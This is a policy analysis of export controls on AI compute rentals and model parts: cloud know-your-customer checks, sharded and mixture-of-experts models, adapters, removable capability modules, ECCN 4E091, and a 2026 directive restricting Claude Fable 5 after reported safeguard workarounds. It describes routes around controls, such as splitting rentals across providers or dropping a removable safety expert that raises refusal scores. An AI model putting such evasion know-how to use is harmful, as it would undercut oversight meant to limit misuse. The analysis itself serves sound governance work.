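There is little public evidence about particular rentals. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that, according to a White House statement in the fall of 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. The GB300 is one of NVIDIA's most powerful systems, and four racks exceed 12 million TPP. Fedasiuk was relaying the claim second-hand and did not say how many servers there were, who owned them or how much of the training ran on them. If his account is accurate, the arrangement would almost certainly need a license today. Whether it was illegal at the time depends on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule and on Moonshot's share of the data center.

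Fedasiuk also mentioned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys NVIDIA chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. These are allegations, and NVIDIA said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted. Diversion means that chips went somewhere they were not supposed to go, but a company can rent out chips without moving them. An inspector who finds every server in its place can therefore rule out diversion without learning who is using the servers.

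Estimates of the total are no more reliable. Fedasiuk pointed out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of NVIDIA's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer is based there. NVIDIA says this figure reflects where customers are invoiced and that it ships very few of the goods to Singapore. Imports to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are better evidence. National Law Review reports that these countries suddenly became leading importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, but the import figures don't show how many of the chips served Chinese renters, how many were smuggled onward and how many met local demand.

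### Checks on the largest customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more selective system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It would cover only customers who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Cloud providers would check these customers, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it as training methods change. Egan and Heim consider cloud access easier to control than chip exports because a provider can limit or end a customer's access at any time, while a government can't easily recall an exported chip.

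Heim, Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could help verify what customers do without reading their data. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them. It can often also see how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. Thousands of chips that run at full capacity for two months and constantly exchange data are probably training a model. Inference tends to be less steady, rising and falling with users' waking hours.

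Egan and Heim's check is a good way to find a large training run at a single provider, and it spares nearly all ordinary customers. Dispersal weakens it in two ways. Low-communication training removes much of the traffic between sites that would show that they belong together, although each site still looks like a training cluster from the inside. A threshold set for frontier models is also far too high for the purposes of the 2026 rule. A company with 758 H100s, just over the limit for restricted companies, would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The United States would need this check for the most capable models, plus one with a lower threshold for customers it distrusts because of who they are.

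### Several providers that share nothing

Suppose a restricted company rents from three unrelated providers. Each can learn from a proper ownership check that the customer is restricted, but none knows how much computing it rents in total. If the customer has to declare its other rentals, a provider could make the contract void if the declaration is false. This takes little effort, but it only works on customers who tell the truth or fear being caught. False declarations would be easier to catch if providers reported rentals to a common office, though providers may resist because the reports would show their sales to particular customers, which are sensitive if leaked to competitors.

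Providers can also use secure multi-party computation to add up their numbers without revealing them. In its simplest form, each provider splits its number into random pieces that add up to the true figure, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Each provider then adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum.

| Provider | Chips rented | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
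|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 120 | −40 | 220 |
| B | 250 | 90 | 310 | −150 |
| C | 450 | 200 | 75 | 175 |
| Announced sum | | 410 | 345 | 245 |

The three sums add up to the true total of 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP. Provider A has seen only two random numbers from the others, 90 and 200, and can't learn anything from those alone. With just three participants, two could combine what they know to work out the third's figure, so the method protects providers better when many take part.

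Adding up a customer's rentals across providers is easier than establishing that they belong to the same customer. A large company may rent through a parent at one provider and a subsidiary at another. Finance partly solves this problem with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code whose public records generally name a company's parents. Providers could require one from any customer that rents more than a single server. A shell company with a false owner would still get through, as it does at banks. A provider could also enter a false number, so someone would have to audit the entries occasionally.

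### A marketplace with no central provider

Some computing marketplaces own no chips. Their software matches hardware owners with renters and passes on the payment. Suppose a restricted company uses such a marketplace to rent 16 H100s from each of 100 owners. It gets about 25 million TPP, twice the American threshold, while each owner supplies about 2% of the threshold.

These owners may count as linked data centers more readily than the unrelated providers do, because the marketplace pools their machines and distributes work among them. That is close to what BIS means by facilities that share resources and balance workloads. But treating the owners as linked would be of little use, since each would need a license because of 99 others whom it doesn't know and whose rentals it can't see.

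The duty makes more sense for whoever can see the whole transaction, which in most marketplaces is the company that runs the website and takes a commission. It could check each customer once for all the owners and keep a running total of the computing that customer rents. The 2026 rule does not clearly cover such a company, because it neither sells nor operates the hardware. BIS would therefore have to name marketplaces explicitly, and would again face doubts about its authority over services.

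A few networks have no such company, only a program on a blockchain that accepts jobs from anyone who can pay. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned another blockchain program, Tornado Cash, which mixes digital money to hide its origin. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the parts of the program that nobody could change or control were not property that the Treasury could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year. A rule requiring a program to check its customers would face similar legal problems.

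Training a large model still needs people, however, and a rule could make the coordinator of a large run, such as Covenant AI in the case of Covenant-72B, responsible for finding out who commissioned it. The hardware owners may also be easier to reach than they seem. Each participant in that run needed eight B200s, which cost several hundred thousand dollars, so most were probably businesses that could keep basic records. Inference is harder to regulate because a customer can send separate questions to many machines without a coordinator.

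### Privacy, cost and lost business

Checking who owns a company is much less intrusive than checking what it computes. The 2026 rule mostly concerns ownership, but its restriction on training models for someone else depends on the purpose of the work. A hospital that trains a model on patient records can reasonably tell its provider that it has no Chinese client, but it should not have to let the provider examine the training data to prove it. Usage records of the kind Heim and colleagues describe are a sensible compromise for large customers, although they too can reveal trade secrets, for example that a company is about to finish a new model.

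The rule also sends customer information to chip sellers, some of which rent out computing themselves and compete with the data centers they supply. BIS asks for information about the data center's checks but, as far as the law firms' summaries show, does not clearly require a list of customer names. An independent auditor could confirm that the checks took place and that restricted customers stay below the limit, but BIS has not said whether it would accept such an audit.

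Fedasiuk thinks that compliance can be as simple as collecting basic customer information and should not cost operators much, while Holland & Knight expect a significant new burden across the supply chain. Both can be right, because the relative cost of a check depends on the size of the order. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a year pays $17.5 million, and a $10,000 investigation of its owners adds less than 0.1 percent. A student group that rents eight H100s for a week pays about $2,700, so even a $500 check would add 19 percent, and the provider would probably turn the group away.

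Banks have reacted to similar duties by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities in war zones, because checking them cost more than they brought in. Cloud providers could likewise drop any company with a Chinese shareholder, including many that the rule does not restrict. Setting a minimum size for detailed checks would protect small companies. For larger companies, BIS could publish examples of ownership structures it considers harmless.

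The rule is partly meant to prevent sales to restricted companies, but losing those sales also has a drawback for security. A Chinese developer that rents abroad leaves records with a provider that can cut it off. If it moves to Huawei chips in China, it will probably get less computing power for its money at first, and American officials will see much less of what it does. BIS reviews applications under the new rule case by case, so it could license some moderate rentals if the provider agrees to report on them. Whether that is wise depends on how good the Chinese alternatives already are, because the United States gives up little by refusing a rental only while the customer lacks a good alternative.

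## Which parts of a model can be held apart, and what is each part worth alone?

A provider can count the chips it rents out, but the parts of a divided model are harder to assess because some do nothing on their own and others are complete models.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. A table at the start turns tokens into lists of numbers, and another at the end turns the last layer's numbers into a prediction of the next token.

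### Shards

A shard can be a run of consecutive layers or a slice of every layer. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and ten companies each hold eight layers, or about 14 gigabytes. The first company turns a user's text into numbers, runs its layers and sends the result to the second. If the model represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, the result is about 16 kilobytes per token. Slicing every layer works poorly over long distances because the holders have to exchange results within each layer.

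A company in the middle of the chain only receives and sends numbers. It can't read a question or write an answer, so its 14 gigabytes are useless alone. But joining shards takes no training, so anyone who collects all ten from the same version has the whole model. Training with DiLoCo creates no shards, since every site keeps a full copy of the model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop people from collecting shards. The researchers work at Pluralis, which wants contributors to share the revenue from a model they train together, and that only works if no contributor can take the whole model.

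Suppose a network splits a model into ten shards, keeps ten copies of each, and assigns the copies to machines at random. An attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the machines has about a 1 percent chance of holding any particular shard at a given time. After 500 reassignments, the attacker has about a 94 percent chance of having held every shard at least once.

The remedy is to keep changing the shards in ways that cancel out. At each boundary, the network picks a random matrix T, then multiplies the last weights of one shard by T and the first weights of the next by its inverse. To use single numbers in place of matrices, if one shard multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, together they multiply by 30. If T is 2, the shards now multiply by 12 and 2.5, which still gives 30, but the old first shard combined with the new second one gives 15. In the attacker example, Long and colleagues' formula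 gives a chance of less than one in a trillion of collecting ten shards that fit together.

Changing the shards every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3 percent and used about 10 percent more memory. When Long and colleagues joined mismatched shards of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, the joined model's perplexity exceeded 60,000, about the same as an untrained model's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Reducing the joined model's perplexity to 20 took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level.

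That would deter most thieves from a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it falls short of the original goal. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an earlier paper on such models, required that extracting a model cost more than training it from scratch. The test was also a simulation on a single machine, and it treated every layer as a separate shard with mismatched boundaries. It therefore gives little evidence about how hard it would be for someone with nine matching shards out of ten to train a replacement for the last.

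Long and colleagues acknowledge that a model is also hard for authorities to inspect or disable when nobody holds all of it. Kryś and colleagues warn that running a model on a fully decentralized network could leave no obvious place to intervene.

In BlockTrain, a method by Toth and Oprisa, each worker trains one block of layers to predict the final text from a noisy version of it, without holding the other blocks. On a small text test, the joined blocks had an error of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained as a whole. Because each block learns to predict the final text instead of an intermediate result, one block may be worth more alone than an ordinary shard.

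### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that experts in an ordinary model of this kind mostly specialize in features such as prepositions and punctuation, rather than in subjects such as chemistry or law.

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one called EMO. Each had 14 billion weights and 128 experts, eight of them active for each token. EMO restricted all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, which encouraged experts to group by subject. The researchers then kept only the shared layers and the 32 experts most relevant to a field such as math or physics, and tested the models in that field. The ordinary model's score fell by more than 10 percentage points and EMO's by about 1. With 16 experts, the scores fell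 by about 15 and 3 points, respectively.

A loss of 10 points is severe for models this weak. The ordinary model scored 42.4 on MMLU with all its experts, so the loss would erase more than half of its lead over random guessing. EMO scored 42.8 with all its experts, though it was slightly worse on most other tests. A quarter of a model's experts can therefore be a working specialist model or close to useless, depending on how the developer trained them. An official could not tell which from the size and format of the files alone.

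Developers can also train experts separately and join them later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method for organizations that can't share their data, such as hospitals and banks:

1. Every data owner downloads the same public model, which has 7 billion weights.
2. The owner copies the model's feed-forward networks and places the copy beside the original.
3. It trains the copy on its own data and freezes the original and the attention layers, so that the copy learns to work with them.
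4. It also trains a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its data, and contributes this list and the trained copy.
5. In the joined model, the router compares each token with the owners' lists and sends it to the four experts that match best.

The data owners never have to train together. Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, code, math and Reddit posts. The joined model had 37 billion weights, which implies about 4.3 billion for each added expert. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The math score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2. The researchers report an average relative gain of 41 percent, but the overall averages of 42.4 and 52.4 imply about 24 percent.

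The experts fit together because each owner prepared its copy to work with the public model. In a smaller test with four datasets, the joined model averaged 46.7 without further training of the router. Without the preparation in step 3, the average fell to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

A bare FlexOlmo expert can't produce text alone because it has no attention layers and no table for turning tokens into numbers, but anyone can download the public model that supplies these. The scores Shi and colleagues give for "individual experts" appear to come from complete models trained on the same data, so they don't show what one bare expert adds.

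Whoever holds an expert may also be able to recover some of the owner's data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 math documents and measured how often each model continued the text almost word for word. The rate was 1.6 percent for a complete model trained on the documents, 0.7 percent for the joined model and 0.1 percent for the public model, which had never seen them. For private records, the researchers recommend a training method that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one record.

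In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to the later stages of training. They started from a finished chat model with 7 billion weights and trained separate experts for math, code, tool use and safety. The joined model's average score over seven categories rose from 31.3 to 49.1, close to the 50.5 they reached by retraining on everything at once. However, its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7.

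Morrison and colleagues found that freezing everything but the expert, as in FlexOlmo, worked poorly. For some experts, they had to let training change the attention layers too, and they averaged the different versions of those layers when they joined the experts. Before joining, each expert was one of two in a complete model that worked alone. The model with the code expert scored 50.4 on code, against 11.8 for the starting model.

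Protective behavior can also be contained in a removable part. With the first three experts, the joined model scored 74.9 on safety tests, which include refusing harmful requests. Adding the safety expert raised the score to 94.0. Someone who received the parts separately could leave that expert out.

### Adapters

An adapter changes a model by adding a small correction to some of its matrices. The most common type is called LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation". The developer leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

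new matrix = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Each has 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78 percent as many as W.

The public model in FlexOlmo has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in every layer would have 32 × 4 × 131,072 weights, or about 16.8 million. At two bytes per weight, the adapter would take up 34 megabytes, while the model takes up 14 gigabytes. At 60 megabits per second, sending the adapter would take less than five seconds, and sending the model would take about half an hour.

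An adapter is useless without the weights W that the developer trained it to correct. Combining them takes one addition per matrix and no training. The user can keep the adapter as a separate file or save the sums as an ordinary model of the original size.

Some of the best evidence on what an adapter can add comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, leaving out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained an adapter for each omitted subject on about 40 million tokens, mixed with general text. With a subject's adapter, the model predicted text in that subject about as well as a model whose training had included it from the start.

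These adapters were much larger than the one in the example. In their tests across model sizes, Roland and colleagues gave each adapter 10 percent as many weights as the model's feed-forward networks. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that would mean a rank of about 205. They warn that adapters may fall behind when there is much more to learn. Adapters from different sources may also not combine well. With all four switched on, the model did worse in every subject than with only the relevant adapter.

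The experiment shows that an adapter can hold knowledge the base model lacks. It doesn't show how much practical skill in a dangerous field an adapter could add to a large open model, since predicting virology papers is far short of helping someone work with a virus.

### Merged models

To merge models, a developer trains several copies of one model on different data, then averages them weight by weight into a single file of the original size. Each trained copy is a complete model, so its holder can use it without the others. Nobody can recover the separate copies from the merged file alone.

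DiLoCo also averages copies of a model, but it does so at least every few hundred steps, so the copies stay close. A merge happens once, after the models may have drifted far apart. Morrison and colleagues tried merging the models for their four subjects. When each model had gone through only the later stages of training, the merged model averaged 36.9, better than the starting model's 31.3 but well below the joined experts' 49.1. When the math and code models had also gone through a longer stage of training on large amounts of text, the merged model's average fell to 6.5.

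Shi and colleagues found modest gains from merging in a test on four datasets. Plain averaging raised the score from the public model's 36.9 to 39.6, and giving more weight to the models best suited to the input raised it to 42.2. Merging is therefore a way to combine small changes with little compute, but it is unreliable for models that have each learned a lot on their own.

### Tools and document stores

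A model can also rely on tools and retrieval stores, which contain none of its weights. A tool is a separate program, such as a calculator or a chemistry simulator, that the model calls by writing a command. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. When a user asks a question, software finds relevant passages in the store and gives them to the model along with the question.

A simulator and a document store are both useful without a model, since a chemist can run the simulator and anyone can read the documents. A model can use either one if it can write a query and interpret the answer, and connecting them doesn't require access to the model's weights. The same store can therefore serve several competing models, and a better model may get more out of the same documents.

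This makes it hard to say how much of a combined ability comes from the store. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 technical questions correctly without the store and 70 with it. The store adds 40 correct answers for that model, but it might add only 5 for a model that already contains most of the information, or none for a model too weak to use the passages.

### Three kinds of value

Legal treatment should depend less on what a part is called than on what a recipient could do with it.

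| Value | Examples | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Useless alone | A shard of a closed model; one expert from an ordinary mixture | Matching parts that others keep to themselves |
| Works alone | A model meant for merging; a group of EMO experts with the shared layers; a tool | Nothing |
| Matters because the rest is free | An adapter or a FlexOlmo expert for an open model | A download |

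File size is a poor guide to a part's value. The 14-gigabyte shard is useless without the other nine, while the 34-megabyte adapter may be all that someone with the open model still needs.

A part can also change groups without anyone altering it. An adapter for a closed model is useless to outsiders until the developer publishes that model or someone steals it. After that, the same file completes a working system. An assessment of a part therefore needs a date and a list of what was freely available then.

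The three groups also need different tests. If a part works alone, an evaluator can test it like any other model. For an adapter to an open model, the useful measurement is the difference the adapter makes, since the recipient already has the open model. An evaluator learns nothing from testing a single shard, so the risk depends on how likely someone is to collect the others.

### Can a dangerous capability be confined to one part?

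If a developer could put everything a model learns about a subject like virology into one module, it could release the rest of the model and give that module only to approved users. Roland and colleagues tested this with GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it. In their main experiment, the shared weights learned from it only half the time. The operator removes the subject by switching its module off.

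Roland and colleagues compare the reduced model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the reduced model predicts text on the removed subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training, so lower is better. When all the training text was labeled, GRAM came close to models that had never seen the subject. When only half was labeled, it did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 against 0.85. Labeled papers seem to make a module also store what the model learns from similar unlabeled papers, although the researchers haven't confirmed this.

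A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, but much of the remaining ability is probably general, since a model that knows English and some biology can guess many of the words in a virology paper. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between the reduced model and the ordinary one widened as models grew. That is encouraging, but the larger sizes had only one training run each, and leading models have far more than 5 billion weights.

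Removal can also be temporary. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined biology to certain weights in a model trained on English Wikipedia and then set those weights to zero. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount needed to teach it to a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to exclude biology. After a method that tries to erase knowledge once training is done, it took only 13 million. But the model had only 254 million weights, and a single H100 at 30 percent utilization could do the 92-million-token retraining in about eight minutes. Roland and colleagues retrained their reduced models on only about half a million tokens, and they expect more data to restore part of what was removed.

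Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of a model like EMO could switch off its biomedical experts where misuse is a concern. Their experiments measured how well a chosen group of experts worked, but not what the model could still do without that group. The remaining experts might contain a good deal of biological knowledge.

The hardest problem is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a weapon, so separating out all the weapons knowledge will also remove some of the vaccine knowledge. The experiments by Roland and Shilov also measured how well models predict text in a subject, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. It is also not known whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

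A joined model may also have a capability that no single part has. In the full FlexOlmo test, the best of the separately trained models scored 56.5 on MMLU and the public model 55.9, but the joined model scored 60.4. Some of that gain may come from using nearly three times as many weights per token. Even so, testing each owner's model and finding it harmless would not establish that the joined model is harmless.

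## When should a set of model parts count as a controlled model?

US officials have tried to answer this question once, by counting the computation used in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, the only US export control written for model weights. The rule is no longer in force, but it specified which training to count in more detail than any other export rule.

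### How ECCN 4E091 worked

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as all the values that a model learns in training. The operation count included pretraining and all later steps, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation. For a simple model, the technical notes give the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each piece of training data.

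The count could also include operations spent on a different model. Developers often train one model on text written by another. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations spent on training it as well. For example, a developer might train a new model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and use text written by its own closed model, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, for a fifth of that training. The new model would count as at least 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations and need a license, although neither model reaches the threshold through its own training.

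BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because models trained with fewer were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It called the number of operations a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. License applications for weights therefore faced a presumption of denial, except for 18 allied destinations. Companies headquartered in the United States or those destinations could keep weights in most other countries without a license if they met security conditions.

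Published weights were exempt at any size. BIS knew of no open model above 10²⁶ at the time, and it judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for now. Two more exemptions followed from this one:

- A closed model was exempt if it took fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one.
- A model built on published weights was exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the number in the first exemption, whichever was higher.

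Both limits would have risen as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that level would need no license, and a developer could add up to 10²⁶ operations to an open model. For the second exemption, the rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵, but a regulation's text normally prevails over its introduction.

The control extended to weights made abroad if a data center produced them with chips subject to US controls. The weights stayed controlled even if a developer later trained them further on other chips. BIS did not say what share of the computing had to run on controlled chips. That share would matter if a developer combined three experts into one model but trained only one of them on such chips.

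BIS did not restrict remote use, so customers anywhere could still use the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another.

### What still applies to weights

The control never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. But a press release can't remove a regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed it in the 2026 remote access rule. The law firm Pillsbury describes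 companies having to weigh the risks for themselves in the meantime. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a rule.

No ECCN specifically lists model weights now, but unpublished weights from the United States are generally still subject to the EAR. Items not listed under any ECCN fall into a catch-all class, EAR99. They can go to most destinations without a license, but not to embargoed countries or to many of the companies on the Entity List. The intended use can also trigger a license requirement. For example, a developer needs a license for a model of any size if it knows a foreign customer will use the weights to design chemical weapons.

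The rules on foreign nationals are harder to apply. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, but releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is not. Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them, but BIS listed 4E091, the entry for weights, as technology, in a document that also describes AI models as software programs. Now that the entry is gone, the category for weights is less clear. The category matters little while weights stay unlisted, because unlisted technology seldom needs a license, but it would matter as soon as the government restricted a particular model.

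### The order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two AI models. On June 9 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group of customers. On June 12 the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive, and calls this the first known use of export control powers on a particular frontier model.

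The provision the department relied on is not public. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the government cited "national security authorities" and that the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around them.

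Anthropic said that officials described only one method, and only verbally, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called the issue minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the department did not respond with a public explanation (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

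The order is hard to reconcile with the ordinary definitions. 4E091 was still formally in the regulations, but it exempted foreign employees of American companies from the license requirement for deemed exports, and BIS had said that it placed no new limits on API access. A person who chats with a model sees neither its weights nor its source code, so it is unclear what technology the company releases. The department could have argued that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The EAR have an entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software", although it excludes vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The department could also have used one of the provisions that let BIS impose a license requirement by notifying a single company. No published account confirms either explanation.

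The order was also hard to carry out selectively, and Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review points out that business customers would have faced the same task, since their own tools and AI agents may pass requests to a restricted model. An engineer in Texas with a Canadian passport might use a coding tool every day without knowing which company's model it uses. A control on access therefore extends to every product that contains the model, while a control on weights applies only to whoever holds the file.

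### Encrypted weights in one country, keys in another

Section 734.18 of the EAR is not specific to AI, but it is relevant to separated model parts. Under section 734.18, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if it is unclassified, it is encrypted end to end, the encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective, and nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed country. End-to-end encryption means that the data stay unreadable from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt them. The sender and the recipient can be the same company.

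Section 734.19 covers "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. If transferring a technology requires authorization, transferring its access information requires comparable authorization when the person transferring it knows that this will lead to an unauthorized release.

Suppose an American developer backs up its weights on the servers of a Brazilian hosting company, and that the hosting company would need a license to receive the readable weights, as it would have under 4E091.

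| What happens | Result under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The developer stores the encrypted file in Brazil and keeps the only key at home | No export |
| The developer knowingly gives the hosting company the key | Needs the same authorization as the weights |
| The developer stores the encrypted file in China and keeps the key at home | Outside the exclusion, so the ordinary export rules apply |
| A rented machine in Brazil decrypts the weights in its memory to run the model | Unclear |

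The last case matters most, because a model is only useful once a machine decrypts it. Transmitting technology out of the country is itself an export, and the exclusion protects only data that stay encrypted between the sender and the recipient. The developer could argue that nobody in Brazil inspects the weights, since BIS defines a "release" as an inspection or exchange that reveals technology to a foreign person, but that argument doesn't address the transmission. A cautious developer would apply for a license before starting the machine. It would also have to check who manages its keys. If the hosting company manages them as part of its service, a third party has the means of decryption, and even the stored backup falls outside the exclusion.

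A key can be split into pieces so that three officers have to act together to use it. The recipient needs all three pieces to unlock the weights, so only handing over the last one would release them. A sender who knows that the other two pieces are on their way to the same recipient would presumably need authorization for the first piece as well, although the regulation doesn't discuss this case.

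The provision also leaves a gap for models with removable knowledge, such as the one whose virology knowledge Roland and colleagues could switch off. Section 734.19 puts software license keys under the same ECCN as the software they unlock, but a note excludes keys that unlock "dormant functionality". If a developer shipped such a model with the virology module switched off and later sent a code to switch it on, the rule on license keys would not cover the code. Under the same note, however, new features may change an item's classification. If the developer had encrypted the module, the rule on access information could apply instead.

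### Shards in three countries

Suppose the developer divides a closed model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, into three shards and places them with independent companies in Canada, Japan and Brazil. If it encrypts the shards and keeps the keys, the answer is the same as for a whole model, and nobody has to decide whether a shard counts as a controlled model. If it doesn't, section 734.18 does not apply. Dividing a model is no substitute for encrypting it because, although a shard is useless alone, anyone who holds an unencrypted one can read all the weights in it.

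4E091 would have required the same authorization for an unencrypted shard containing a third of the weights as for all of them, because the entry covered any value learned in training and set no minimum quantity. A company in Brazil that wanted to collect the other two shards would have needed BIS to authorize the shipments from Canada and Japan too. Under present law, each shard is an unlisted item that can normally be shipped without a license, and no provision counts the shards together when they arrive in the same place.

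Even 4E091 would not have covered companies using their shards together without moving them. If the three companies answered a question from a user in a fourth country, they would send each other only intermediate results, which are computed from the user's text and are not values learned in training. The user would get the full benefit of the model without any weights crossing a border.

### Adding up the work of two companies

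Training operations are simple to count when one company does all the training. But suppose company A trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and company B trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Under 4E091, A's model was below the threshold. If A kept it closed and licensed it to B, B's version exceeded the threshold and needed an export license, although B did little more than a quarter of the work. If A had published its weights, B's version would have been exempt only up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations. B used more than that, so its version would still have needed an export license unless open models had raised the limits enough to exempt it, which would have happened once matching the best open model took more than 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

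California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, has nearly the same threshold. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and later modifications, so B's version qualifies. However, the law defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power the developer itself used or plans to use, and B used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations. On a literal reading, B's version would be a frontier model, but neither company would have a frontier developer's duties.

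Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. B's modification took 37.5 percent of the original's 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so B becomes a provider. Both versions also exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

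| Rule | What it compares | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (rescinded) | A's and B's operations together, with 10²⁶ | License required to export the weights |
| SB 53 | Both together for the model, B's own for the developer | Frontier model, but B's duties are doubtful |
| EU guidelines | B's operations with a third of A's | B becomes a provider |

The two rules give different results if B adds only 2.2 × 10²⁵. With a closed base model, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 would still have required a license. B's share is 27.5 percent, so B does not become a provider under the guidelines. The results differ partly because the rules have different purposes. An export control restricts a file based on how powerful it is, whoever made it, while the EU rules determine which company should document and test the changes.

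Several small modifications in a row are another problem. If B and then C each add 2 × 10²⁵ operations to A's model, neither addition reaches a third of the training that came before it, although together they equal half of A's training. If A's model was open, the result under 4E091 would have depended on whether B published its version. If B kept it closed and passed it only to C, the two additions would have counted together, and their total of 4 × 10²⁵ would have exceeded the allowance. If B published it, the count would have restarted at zero for C. There is some logic to this, since anyone could have B's version after publication, and a license requirement for C's version would protect only what C had added.

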